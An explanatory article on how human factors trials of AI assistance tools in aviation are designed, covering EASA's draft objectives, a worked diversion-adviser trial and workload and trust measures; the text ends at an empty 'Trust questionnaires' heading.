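# Human factors testing of AI assistance tools in aviation: how use-case trials are designed and what they show about operator trust

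## What Level 1 and Level 2 AI are, and what a use-case trial tests

In human factors testing of AI assistance tools in aviation, pilots or air traffic controllers do part of their job with a tool while researchers record how they perform and what they think of it. Most of this testing happens in simulators. *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial from the Technical University of Munich. An airline pilot flies a simulated jet towards the runway. The person running the simulation acts as air traffic control and in some runs directs the aircraft onto its final approach late, with little distance left to slow down. When a model predicts that the approach is likely to become unstable (for example, too fast or without the flaps set for landing), a caution appears on the pilot's main display before the point at which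 the airline requires a stable approach. The pilot can correct, carry on, or go around (break off the landing and climb away). Afterwards, the pilot fills in questionnaires and gives an interview.

The pilots flew 24 approaches in this trial and generally liked the display. But when the aircraft came in fast, the assistant fell short of one of its objectives, preventing avoidable go-arounds. The pilots' approval and the tool's performance were separate findings, and neither is enough to tell whether the pilots trusted the caution as much as it deserved.

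### Who decides and who acts

European rules for tools like this are still in preparation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts safety rules for the EU. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March, EASA (2024) sorts AI tools into levels. Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI teams with a person, and can select and carry out actions while that person keeps oversight. The guidance in that issue does not cover Level 3, advanced automation. EASA splits each level in two according to how much the system does and how much authority is kept by the operator, the pilot, controller or other professional who uses the tool. Authority means being able to decide without the other party's approval.

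| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Operator's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The operator, with better information | The operator | Full | A system predicts an aircraft's climb and descent rates for a controller |
| 1B, assistance | The operator, choosing among options from the system | The operator | Full | A system proposes a radio frequency and the pilot accepts or amends it |
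| 2A, cooperation | The operator, or the system under the operator's direction | The system, on tasks fixed in advance | Full: the operator can check every decision and override every action | A system decides at the last permitted height to continue an automatic landing, and the pilot can still go around |
| 2B, collaboration | Both, with some decisions left to the system | Both, dividing the tasks anew as the situation changes | Partial: the operator can still intervene in every action | A virtual co-pilot shares the flying with one human pilot and discusses changes of plan in ordinary speech |

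The scheme is based on an older model of automation that divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A tool that supports either of the first two steps is Level 1A, and one that supports the decision is Level 1B. A tool that carries out the action itself is generally Level 2.

A diversion assistant shows how small the difference between 1A and 1B can be. When a flight cannot reach its destination, the pilots must choose another airport, weighing fuel, runway and weather. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built several versions of a tool for this and tested them with 32 professional pilots. In one version, the pilot selects the type of emergency, and the tool ranks the surrounding airports and recommends up to three. Another version marks possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red throughout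 the flight, even before an emergency, without recommending an airport. Under EASA's rule, the first version is 1B and the second is 1A, though both show the same map and table of airports.

The line between 1B and 2A is harder to apply, and EASA's text is inconsistent about it. In the overview, the operator carries out all actions at Level 1, but a later note allows automatic action at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. Yet EASA assigns Level 2A to an assistant that configures the aircraft for landing after the pilot has made the decision. A developer whose tool executes the pilot's choice at the press of a button could find support for either level. When the level is unclear, EASA's rule is to assume the higher one. A tool's level is fixed and reflects the most it can do, even if it mostly displays information.

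It also matters what a tool does when the operator doesn't respond. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European research project HAIKU, describes a tower tool that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway. If the controller does nothing, the tool implements its suggestion after a short time. The project rates the tool 2A. The suggestion looks like advice on the screen, but a controller who is busy with something else has in effect agreed to it.

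### Human factors work, use cases and kinds of trial

Human factors is the discipline that fits equipment and procedures to what people can do. It began with the physical side of work, such as where to put the instruments and controls in a cockpit. By the 1980s and 1990s, computers had taken over much of the handling, and attention moved to what operators notice, understand and remember. According to the HAIKU paper, the introduction of cockpits with electronic displays at first brought a run of accidents in which automation played a part. The paper also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automation tends to leave people with long monitoring and rare, crucial interventions, for which they need more training rather than less. Both are reasons to test an assistant together with its operator, because good results for the software alone don't show what happens when a tired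 pilot has to use it.

Researchers do that testing on use cases. A use case describes a specific operator using a specific tool for a specific task, such as an airline crew using a diversion assistant to choose an airport. A scenario is one concrete run of the use case, with a setting, a triggering event and the sequence of actions that follows. The diversion use case could include one scenario with a sick passenger over the Alps and another with a closed runway and little fuel. EASA wants scenarios to cover both normal operation and degraded operation, in which the AI does not perform as it should.

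A paper walkthrough takes less time and equipment than other ways of examining a use case, needing only a room and a few hours. Operators or designers go through a written scenario step by step and say what they would do and what information they would miss. This helps identify scenarios that pilots would find unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues held a focus group with four additional pilots for a similar purpose before their main study. But people are poor judges of what they would do under time pressure, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would behave.

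A mock-up adds something to look at and touch, from drawn screens to a partly working prototype. It can show whether operators find the right button or misread a colour. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, the operator works in real time and the simulated aircraft or traffic responds to each action, so a slow or wrong decision has consequences within the run. Ternus (2024) took one pilot assistant through most of this sequence, beginning with an expert workshop, then reworking the interface repeatedly, and ending with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 cockpit simulator. This last step costs far more because every run occupies a simulator, a crew of researchers and a licensed professional. In JARVIS, another European project, 21 commercial pilots flew three phases of flight with and without an assistant. The study ran from 29 September to 30 October 2025, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital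 assistant for pilots*.

Flight tests cost the most and are the most realistic only in some respects. The aircraft, noise and weather are real, but the emergency usually cannot be. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes pilots in a light aircraft acting out drowsiness, incapacitation and a passenger's illness so that the system could respond. This tests the system's detection and its handover of tasks, but it reveals less about a drowsy pilot, since the pilot playing the part is alert and knows what is coming. Simulators can go further because they can run emergencies that are too dangerous to fly. Aeronautics Magazine's *Air Force tests AI copilot to reduce pilot workload* reports that a university team and the US Air Force Test Pilot School evaluated a fault-diagnosis assistant in the air but ran the scenarios too dangerous to fly, including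 cascading equipment failures, on the ground.

### Workload and situation awareness

Workload, one of two quantities that come up in nearly every such trial, is the mental and physical demand a task places on an operator relative to the operator's available capacity. A radio call adds little workload in cruise but a lot during an engine fire. Too little workload is a problem as well as too much, because attention drifts. An AI assistant could cause both problems if it leaves the operator with long quiet stretches and then a sudden peak in workload when it stops working.

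Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews the work of Mica Endsley, the human factors researcher who proposed these three parts. In a diversion, for example, a pilot has to notice that an airport's weather report mentions a storm, understand that the storm rules out the longer runway, and project that the shorter one will be wet by the time the aircraft arrives. Each step can fail separately. Endsley's analysis of accidents from 1989 to 1992 includes a flight that ran out of fuel after the crew and the controller between them made errors at all three stages.

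Workload and the operator's knowledge of the situation do not have to improve together. A tool that picks the airport saves the pilot the work of comparing airports, but the pilot learned about the wet runway by making that comparison. To show a benefit, a trial therefore has to establish what the operator still knew as well as whether workload fell.

### Trust, reliance and why they come apart

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a machine. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the operator follows, checks or ignores the tool. In their model, beliefs about a tool shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the tool, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere, as when an operator trusts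 a tool but has no time to switch it on, or when switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance without first changing trust.

Trust questionnaires alone can mislead about whether pilots will follow a tool's recommendation. Suppose two pilots try a diversion assistant. One rates her trust at six out of seven but ignores its recommendation because she had settled on an airport ten minutes before the emergency. The other rates his trust at two but follows the recommendation at once because smoke in the cabin leaves him no time to compare airports.

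Experiments have produced the same split. In *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (Cafarelli and Hansman, 2010), US Air Force pilots flew missions in an F-16 simulator with a missile warning sensor whose false alarm rate varied. As false alarms rose, the pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred a less automated setting. Even when they expressed little trust in the automation, they still preferred some to none, which the researchers put down to how hard and dangerous the task was without it. Gawron describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing.

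General attitudes do not reliably predict what people do either. Researchers use a 20-item questionnaire to measure "complacency potential", a person's readiness to rely on automation. Lee and See cite a study in which high scorers detected 53.4% of automation failures and the others 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Gawron summarises a later experiment with 40 students in which high scorers were worse at monitoring, as expected. Because these results conflict, a score on such a scale cannot replace observing people's behaviour.

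Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the usual terms for inappropriate reliance. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads operators to stop monitoring or to let the tool bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting a tool that would have helped, commonly after too many false alarms. In a trial of a tool that gives advice, over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

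Ideally, a trial shows that operators have calibrated trust, meaning their trust matches how reliable the tool is in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They add that trust can be too coarse. For example, a pilot may trust a tool equally for every task although it handles runway data well and weather badly, or may barely adjust that trust when the tool's reliability drops.

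Calibration also depends on how often the problem occurs, which Parasuraman and Riley say designers neglect when they set alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 out of 1,000 approaches become unstable, and that an AI assistant warns the pilot on 95% of those and gives false warnings on 5% of the rest. That makes 19 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so a pilot who sees a warning should expect it to be right about 28% of the time. In a simulator trial where half the approaches become unstable, the same assistant's warnings would be right 95% of the time. A pilot who learned in that trial how much to trust the warnings would trust them far too much in airline service.

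### Three questions in one trial

Projects often use a single trial to find out whether written guidance is usable, whether a tool is good, and whether operators' trust in the tool is calibrated, although these three questions need different evidence.

The HAIKU paper treats as a separate research question whether project teams can apply the requirements and find design improvements they would otherwise have missed. Design teams are the ones who can judge whether the guidance is usable, but a team may find a checklist clear and helpful and still build a poor assistant. Pilots in a simulator can contribute only indirectly, by showing whether a change prompted by the guidance made any difference.

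To judge the tool, researchers need a comparison, usually with the same task done without it. Zhang and colleagues therefore included a version with no AI, along with one that combined the continuous markings with recommendations. Pilots decided faster with the combination, and the markings helped them think beyond what the system covered. These results are about the design and don't depend on how the pilots felt about it.

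Testing whether operators' trust is well calibrated requires a tool that is sometimes wrong. If 20 pilots follow an assistant's advice through six scenarios and the advice is correct in all six, their behaviour is equally consistent with well-judged trust and blind trust. The JARVIS study was designed to find out how much pilots need to know about the AI to build "sufficient trust". That is a reasonable question about acceptance, but answering it could not reveal whether pilots trusted the AI too much. To detect excessive trust, experimenters have to plant an error, either wrong or missing advice, in an otherwise ordinary scenario and compare how often operators follow the tool when it is wrong with how often they follow it when it is right.

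## From EASA's written guidance to a test scenario

EASA's guidance gives no instructions for planting an error in a diversion assistant. The 2024 concept paper consists of numbered objectives for the applicant, the organisation that seeks approval for a tool. Under many of them, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", a provisional idea of how an applicant could show that the tool meets the objective. The human factors chapter sets no minimum number of pilots for a test and no limit on how many of them may follow bad advice, so whoever runs the trial has to decide both.

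### What the objectives ask for

The chapter contains 44 objectives in five groups.

| Group | Objectives | Subject | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations during operation | EXP-10 to EXP-19 | What the tool explains, when and in how much detail; warnings about unsafe operating conditions | 1B and 2 |
| Human-AI teaming | HF-01 to HF-09 | Shared awareness, cross-checks, counter-proposals, division of tasks | 2 |
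| Interaction | HF-10 to HF-25 | Speech, gestures, and switching between ways of communicating | 2 |
| Error management | HF-26 to HF-30 | Preventing, tolerating and detecting the operator's errors | 2 |
| Failure management | HF-31 to HF-34 | Diagnosing a failure, proposing a remedy, keeping logs | 2 |

Level 1A does not appear in the table because EASA expects such tools not to change the operator's work, so the existing rules for interface design are enough. Of the 34 objectives for Level 2, 14 apply only if the tool uses speech or gestures. EASA names workload management as one of the chapter's themes, but the chapter has no section on it and none of the 44 objectives sets a requirement for it.

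EXP-12 is probably the most useful objective for a tool that gives advice. It requires an explanation that lets the operator judge whether the tool's decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests the explanation could include the tool's goal, its data sources, the circumstances it took into account and the weight it gave to each factor. A diversion assistant might show the runway length next to an airport's name, along with the time of the weather report it used.

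Under EXP-15, the developer has to decide when an explanation appears, given how urgent the situation is and what the operator needs. In EASA's example, an assistant that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew before doing so, because the gear affects the aircraft's performance. When time is critical, an explanation may not help right away and can come later.

Two of the Level 2 objectives show how much more EASA expects from a tool that teams with a person. Under HF-05, the tool should recognise when the operator's plan is not the best one, propose a better plan and argue for it. It must also be able to handle a refusal. EASA has in mind operators so busy that they fixate on one solution. HF-29 covers mistakes in using the tool. If a pilot enters a wrong value, there must be a chance to notice it, for example because the tool displays the entry before acting on it.

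EASA discusses explanations largely as a way to build trust, though it notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not do so. This exception is just as important for calibrated trust, because a good explanation should make the pilot trust bad advice less.

### Rules still in draft

None of these objectives is binding yet. The first formal step is a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA), a draft on which EASA invites public comment. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that it covers Level 1 and Level 2 and includes human factors. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking, names Issue 2 of the concept paper as the basis for the work. Trials built on Issue 2 should therefore remain relevant, even if the wording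 changes.

The comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026 (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025), but Ryan still described it as a future step in September.

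In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as adding Level 3, reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and symbolic AI (systems that work from explicit rules and logic). Hecker, Asher and colleagues mention in the *EASA Scientific Committee Annual Report 2024* that the teaming objectives were refined that year. If researchers say their trial tests "the EASA guidance", they should therefore name the issue and quote the objective so readers know which wording the pilots' results support.

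### The cockpit rule that already applies

Cockpit equipment had a human factors rule, CS 25.1302, long before these drafts. It was added in the third amendment to CS-25, the certification specifications for large aeroplanes. Its first three paragraphs are meant to prevent errors by making equipment easy to use. Because crews will still make some errors, the fourth requires equipment that lets them manage those errors, as far as practicable. This fourth paragraph applies to crews acting in good faith and doesn't cover errors of manual flying skill.

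EASA considers this rule a valid starting point for Level 1 AI. A pilot who chooses too short a runway because an assistant recommended it has presumably acted in good faith, so the fourth paragraph arguably already covers over-reliance on a Level 1 tool.

Applicants can show compliance using AMC 25.1302, an accompanying document of best practices agreed between EASA and industry. It covers controls, information presentation, system behaviour and crew error management, and recommends human factors methods for evaluating a design. In its summary, EASA describes the probability of crew error as impossible to predict. This is consistent with a rule based on design principles, and CS 25.1302 therefore gives developers no permitted error rate to use as the pass mark for a trial.

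The wider certification process does not supply one either. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, describes that process as a combination of safety analysis, ground tests (some of them in simulators) and flights by licensed test pilots. The safety analysis relies on techniques such as fault trees, which trace an accident back through combinations of failures. Lanzi and colleagues consider these techniques unsuitable for analysing human performance because they handle dependencies and changing situations poorly. A wrong recommendation may be harmless to a pilot with time to check it and dangerous to one flying through a storm. Researchers have to put pilots in both situations to find out.

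Air traffic control has no counterpart to CS 25.1302. EU law requires a safety assessment when a change affects equipment, procedures or people, but it sets no human factors requirements for the design of new equipment. For methods, EASA refers developers to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and to SESAR, the EU's research programme for modernising air traffic management.

### HUCAN's test on paper

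The SESAR project HUCAN examined how well EASA's guidance and SESAR's methods fit together. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues compared EASA's concept paper with the handbook for SESAR projects in five areas: operational concept, safety, security, ethics and human factors. They used a checklist to look for differences in aims, documents, timing and the people involved. On human factors, they found that SESAR's process was mature, with clear guidance and practical tools, but that EASA's guidance lacked standard assessment methods and AI-specific performance indicators.

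In its concept paper, EASA calls for rigorous testing with as broad a range of users as possible (HF-26) and for user trials that compare the tool's picture of the situation with the operator's (HF-27). It does not specify a method for either. Lanzi and colleagues propose adding measures of teaming, trust and the quality of explanations to SESAR's assessments, so that the results could count as evidence for EASA's objectives.

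No operator used a tool in this comparison, so it can show that the guidance lacks methods, but it cannot show that SESAR's methods would detect a bad assistant. An expert group that included EASA found the analysis useful and complete. The evidence on human factors is thinner than that endorsement suggests, because the paper gives them only a short summary, while safety and security get detailed tables. The team also left the means of compliance to EASA.

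HUCAN's assessment cycle helps a trial team more directly. The team first sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable performance. It then describes the operation, lists the conditions that can vary, and builds scenarios in which those conditions lead to harm. Finally, it assesses the scenarios, weighs the results together, and collects better data if the results are too uncertain. Developers in the expert group found the process difficult to apply and asked for operational guidelines.

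### Building a trial of a diversion adviser

A hypothetical company has developed a diversion adviser, a Level 1B tool that ranks up to three airports and gives reasons for each. Similar tools are being developed. FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026, Ryan reported. The hypothetical company can afford 20 airline pilots, who each fly four simulator runs. In one run, the adviser's top recommendation is wrong.

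The team begins by breaking the pilot's job into steps, a method called hierarchical task analysis. To divert, a pilot has to realise that the destination is no longer an option, find airports within range, check their weather and runways, choose one, tell air traffic control and enter the new route. The adviser takes over the search and some of the checking. Laying out the steps shows which information pilots no longer find for themselves. It also gives the team a clear moment to record the decision, when the pilot radios the new destination. Much of this work can also be used in the application for approval, because EASA requires applicants to list a tool's users, their tasks and the division of work.

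The team then chooses four events. Lanzi and colleagues recommend looking at both frequent conditions, such as normal sensor errors and typical human reaction times, and rare ones, such as system failures and extreme weather. The team therefore picks two fairly ordinary events, fog at the destination and a sick passenger, and two rarer ones, a hydraulic failure that lengthens the landing and a blocked runway with storms nearby. Each event also needs a trap, an airport that looks like the best choice until someone reads the latest weather or runway report. Before the trial, three experienced pilots who will not take part agree on the best airport for each event and confirm that the trap is unsuitable.

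In one run, the pilot has no adviser but still has all the charts, weather messages and runway reports, because a baseline that withheld information would make almost any tool look good. This run also shows how often pilots choose the wrong airport unaided. If a pilot would have chosen that airport anyway, the adviser's bad recommendation did not cause the mistake.

Pilots improve with practice and tire over a session, and some events are harder than others. To keep these effects apart from the adviser's, all 20 pilots fly the same four events in the same order, while the help they get rotates between groups of five:

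| Group | Run 1: fog | Run 2: sick passenger | Run 3: hydraulic failure | Run 4: blocked runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No adviser | Right advice | Wrong advice | Right advice |
| B | Right advice | No adviser | Right advice | Wrong advice |
| C | Right advice | Wrong advice | Right advice | No adviser |
| D | Wrong advice | Right advice | No adviser | Right advice |

Five pilots face each event without the adviser, five with wrong advice and ten with right advice. The trial therefore has 20 runs without the adviser, 20 with wrong advice and 40 with right advice. An easy event or a late run can no longer favour one condition over another.

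Even with rotation, a pilot who catches the adviser in an error may distrust it for the rest of the session, and group D could do so from the first run. Half of the 40 runs with correct advice come before the error and half after it, so comparing the two halves gives a rough check for this effect, though the later runs also benefit from practice. The team could instead put the error last for everyone. The error would then not affect trust in the earlier runs, but the team could not separate over-reliance from the effects of tiredness or a hard final event.

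Before the first run, each pilot spends 40 minutes learning to use the adviser. Otherwise, the trial would measure how well people cope with an unfamiliar screen. EASA regards training as a kind of advance explanation, since pilots use what they learned to interpret the tool in flight. Under EXP-18, training must include what to do when the tool's own monitoring reports low confidence or conditions outside its design range. The instructor therefore explains which data the adviser uses and that they can be out of date, but does not reveal or hint that a run will contain an error, because pilots who suspect a trick will check everything more carefully than on a normal working day.

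The planted error is that the adviser ranks the trap airport first because its runway or weather data are out of date. The real tool has to be capable of making such an error, and the pilot has to be able to discover it from information in the cockpit. Otherwise, following the advice would be reasonable and would be little evidence of over-reliance. If the software does not fail on cue, a researcher in another room can produce the adviser's output by hand. This technique is known as Wizard of Oz, and Lanzi and colleagues include it in HUCAN's toolbox. At the end, the team tells the pilots about the error and asks them not to mention it to colleagues who have yet to fly.

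One in three recommendations is wrong in this trial, far more than an airline would tolerate. Pilots who notice may become more suspicious than they would be in service, so the trial will, if anything, underestimate over-reliance. More runs with correct advice would help, but they would lengthen the trial. It already takes 60 hours in total, three for each pilot: 40 minutes of training, four 25-minute runs, five minutes of questionnaires on workload and trust after each run, and a 20-minute interview.

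The company also has to decide who acts as first officer. In this design, a researcher takes the role, follows a script and does not comment on the advice. Two real pilots would be closer to airline practice, where the second pilot might catch the error. But 20 pilots make only 10 crews, which would halve the number of decisions in every condition.

### From one objective to a pass mark

The team can use this design to turn EXP-12 into a test. In the hydraulic failure scenario, the adviser recommends an airport whose runway would be long enough if it were dry. Its explanation gives the runway length, the condition "dry" and the time of the weather report. A newer report, which the pilot can call up, mentions standing water. With water on the runway and weakened brakes, the aircraft can no longer stop in the available length. An effective explanation gives the pilot enough information to question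 the recommendation.

The test records which airport the pilot names on the radio. A pilot who names the adviser's first choice is counted as following its advice, whatever the pilot later says about trust.

Suppose the team counts the trial as a pass if no more than 2 of the 20 pilots follow the wrong advice and pilots follow the right advice in at least 32 of the 40 runs. The second condition is needed because pilots who rejected every recommendation would meet the first. Both numbers are invented, as EASA provides none. With a sample this small, even a pass would leave a lot of uncertainty about pilots in general. A more defensible limit would account for how often pilots choose the trap airport without the adviser and how bad the consequences would be.

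The team has to write these numbers down before the first pilot arrives. Lanzi and colleagues put performance criteria in the first step of their cycle. A team that chose its criterion afterwards could pick whichever measure looked favourable, and a trial like this produces many, such as decision times and questionnaire scores. If each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of looking favourable by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

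Even then, a pass would not quite establish what EXP-12 requires. Some pilots check the latest weather out of habit and would have rejected the airport without reading the explanation. The interviewer can ask what made them suspicious, but people's accounts of their own decisions are not very reliable. To isolate the explanation's effect, half the pilots would have to use a version without it, leaving ten in each group. Without that comparison, the trial tests only whether pilots can judge the advice using everything in the cockpit, though that may be what a regulator cares about most.

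### Objectives that resist a test

Some objectives can be checked without a simulator. EXP-10 requires the applicant to characterise the need for an explanation of each relevant output, which can be done through analysis and documents. HF-21 requires a way to turn off spoken conversation and use another form of interaction instead. An inspector can check in a few minutes that the switch works, though only a trial would show whether pilots find it under pressure.

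Over-reliance is harder to test. The only objective that names it is ET-02, in the concept paper's section on ethics. Under ET-02, the applicant should ensure that the tool bears "no risk of creating over-reliance". No trial can demonstrate that. If one pilot in 50 would follow the wrong advice, a group of 20 would probably not include any such pilot. The objective becomes testable only once someone replaces "no risk" with a maximum rate for a particular kind of error in a particular situation. HF-26 has a similar problem. It requires a design that minimises the likelihood of operator errors, but a developer can never show that the minimum has been reached. A trial can still usefully show that one design leads to fewer errors than another.

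Under HF-07, a Level 2 tool should detect poor decisions by the operator when time is short, and then alert and assist. This is hard to test because experimenters can't plant an error in a pilot as they can in a tool. They have to wait for real mistakes, and 20 competent professionals may make only a handful. EASA also points out that whether a decision is good depends on what the person knew and was trying to achieve, so experts would have to judge each case. Actors could make mistakes on cue, as in DLR's flights, but that would not show whether a pilot who is convinced of her plan would listen to the alert.

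Some objectives can conflict. HF-02 calls for a tool that strengthens the operator's situation awareness, and EASA expects that the tool will often have the more complete picture. HF-03 calls for shared situation awareness, which EASA says should reflect the operator's. Suppose a pilot believes a runway is dry while the tool has data showing it is wet. If the tool changes its assessment to match the pilot's, a test of agreement would record a success even as the danger increases. A sensible test would have to compare both assessments with the actual state of the runway.

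Under objective EXP-13, developers should base the amount of detail in an explanation partly on the operator's general trust in the tool. EASA suggests that an operator with low trust may want more information to build trust and accept the decision. A trial could easily measure whether extra detail raises acceptance, but if the pilot knows the tool is unreliable in bad weather, higher acceptance in a storm is the wrong result. To set a pass mark for EXP-13, a team first needs to know how often the tool is right in the test conditions.

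## How workload, trust and reliance are measured

During each run in the diversion-adviser trial, the simulator records which airport the pilot chooses, which reports the pilot opens and how long the decision takes. The pilot then spends five minutes on questionnaires about workload and trust. The answers can conflict with the recordings. For example, a pilot may report low workload and high trust after accepting a recommendation that would have caused a runway overrun.

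### Rating workload after the run

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, reviews the research behind it, in which people rated ten possible workload factors in 16 experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations. The final version has six scales, three for the task (mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand, or time pressure) and three for how the person coped with it (effort, frustration and their own performance). The pilot marks each scale on a line with 20 intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. On the performance scale, a high rating means the pilot thinks the run went badly.

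Two pilots can find a task equally hard for different reasons, so each pilot also compares the scales with one another. Six scales make 15 possible pairs, and for every pair the pilot picks the scale that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the pilot picks a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5. The weights always add up to 15, hence the formula:

Workload score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

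Suppose a pilot gives these answers after the hydraulic failure:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 75 | 5 | 375 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 950 |

The weighted score is 950 ÷ 15, or about 63, while the plain average of the six ratings is 50. Many researchers skip the weighting and report the plain average, according to the research firm MeasuringU. In studies comparing the two, the unweighted score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less, and sometimes no different. A reader who sees a score of 63 in one trial and 50 in another should therefore check how each team calculated it.

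*Weight watchers*, a critique of the method, notes that the weighting gives people no direct way to rate two scales as equally important. A pilot whose choices are consistent will always end up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, even if mental demand and time pressure mattered about the same. The scale weighted 0 then drops out of the score, so the pilot in the example could have rated physical demand at 90 without changing the result.

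NASA's manual includes advice that would save the diversion team time. Pilots don't have to repeat the 15 comparisons after every run if the runs are similar enough, because separate weights for each version of a task made the score only slightly more sensitive. Pilots can also give their ratings later, while watching a recording. In a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation, these later ratings correlated highly with those given at the time. The team could let the pilot finish the run, then stop the video at the moment the recommendation appeared and ask for a rating of that minute alone.

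Versions of the questionnaire also differ. *NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX)*, a description of the method for air traffic control, lists "emotional stress" where NASA's version has "frustration". NASA considered the two redundant when it shortened an earlier version, but a controller can find heavy traffic stressful without being frustrated by the tool.

No NASA-TLX score marks the point at which a task becomes unsafe. A score of 63 means little until it is compared with the same pilot's score in a similar run without the adviser.

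### Measuring workload during the run

A workload rating given at the end of a simulation can miss a short peak. To catch these peaks, researchers often use the Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) in air traffic control simulations. At fixed intervals, typically every two minutes, a prompt appears and the controller presses one of five buttons, from 1 for under-used to 5 for overloaded. Answering takes a second or two but interrupts the work, and the ratings show when workload rose but not why. An overloaded controller may also ignore the prompt, so leaving missed answers out of the average could hide those peaks.

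Pilots use the Bedford scale, developed with test pilots at a British research establishment, to rate workload by how much spare capacity they had. They answer up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was possible to complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without being reduced. The answers narrow the choice to a few ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means the pilot had to abandon the task. Pilots usually give the rating after a task or between two phases of it. Unlike a NASA-TLX score, a rating of 7 can be interpreted on its own, because it means the pilot considered the workload intolerable. But pilots have to estimate capacity they never had to use, and the rating does not identify the source of the workload.

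Researchers can test spare capacity directly with a secondary task. The pilot might press a button whenever a tone sounds, and slower or missed responses suggest that flying and deciding leave less attention for anything else. Because the task continues throughout the run, it can change the behaviour the trial is meant to observe. For example, a pilot who concentrates on the tones may check the adviser's weather data less carefully. Routine radio calls are a better choice in a cockpit because answering them is already part of the job, but sending one every ten seconds would make the flight unrealistic.

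Sensors on the body can record continuously without asking the pilot to do anything. They pick up changes that usually accompany mental effort but also have other causes:

| Signal | Usual change as mental effort rises | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | Beats faster and at more even intervals | Talking, physical effort, fear |
| Pupils | Widen | Dim light |
| Blinking | Becomes less frequent during demanding visual work | Tiredness, dry air |
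| Brain waves | More slow "theta" activity at the front of the head, less "alpha" activity | Eye and muscle movements, drowsiness |

These signals vary so much between people that each pilot needs a resting measurement for comparison. Even then, they are better evidence of effort than of opinions. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes an air traffic project that planned to use neurophysiological measures to assess workload, stress and operators' acceptance of AI explanations. A rise in brain activity might show that a controller worked hard on an explanation, but not whether the controller was right to accept it.

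Pilots may also object to the sensors. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) accept that eye tracking, heart monitoring and brain recordings could help with safety. They want participation to be voluntary and reject any use for surveillance or punishment. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey in which aviation professionals rated their trust in an AI system that monitors a pilot's physiological data to assess workload. The average rating was 3.86 out of 7. One respondent wrote that nothing could make the system acceptable and that they would quit. The survey was about monitoring at work, and a trial that deletes its data afterwards is less threatening. But a team that requires sensors may still end up with pilots who are unusually willing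 to be monitored.

### Why workload measures disagree

Some disagreement between workload ratings comes from timing. In a 25-minute run with an ISA prompt every two minutes, a pilot answers 12 times. If 11 answers are 2 and one, given while the pilot is choosing an airport, is 5, the average is 2.25, which suggests an easy flight. A pilot who fills in the NASA-TLX afterwards may remember mainly the two difficult minutes and give a high score. Both results are accurate, but the average is the wrong figure for judging a tool that pilots use for two minutes.

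The measures also cover different things. A pilot can respond to a harder task by trying harder, which raises heart rate but leaves performance the same. If the adviser's screen is irritating to use, frustration may raise the NASA-TLX score while the response to tones doesn't change. A team that expects all its measures to agree will be tempted to discard any that doesn't, so it should decide beforehand what it will use each one to find out.

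Lower workload is not always good either, because a pilot who accepts a wrong recommendation at once has less to do than one who checks it. If the adviser appears to reduce workload most in the runs where it is wrong, pilots may be accepting its recommendations without checking them.

### Trust questionnaires

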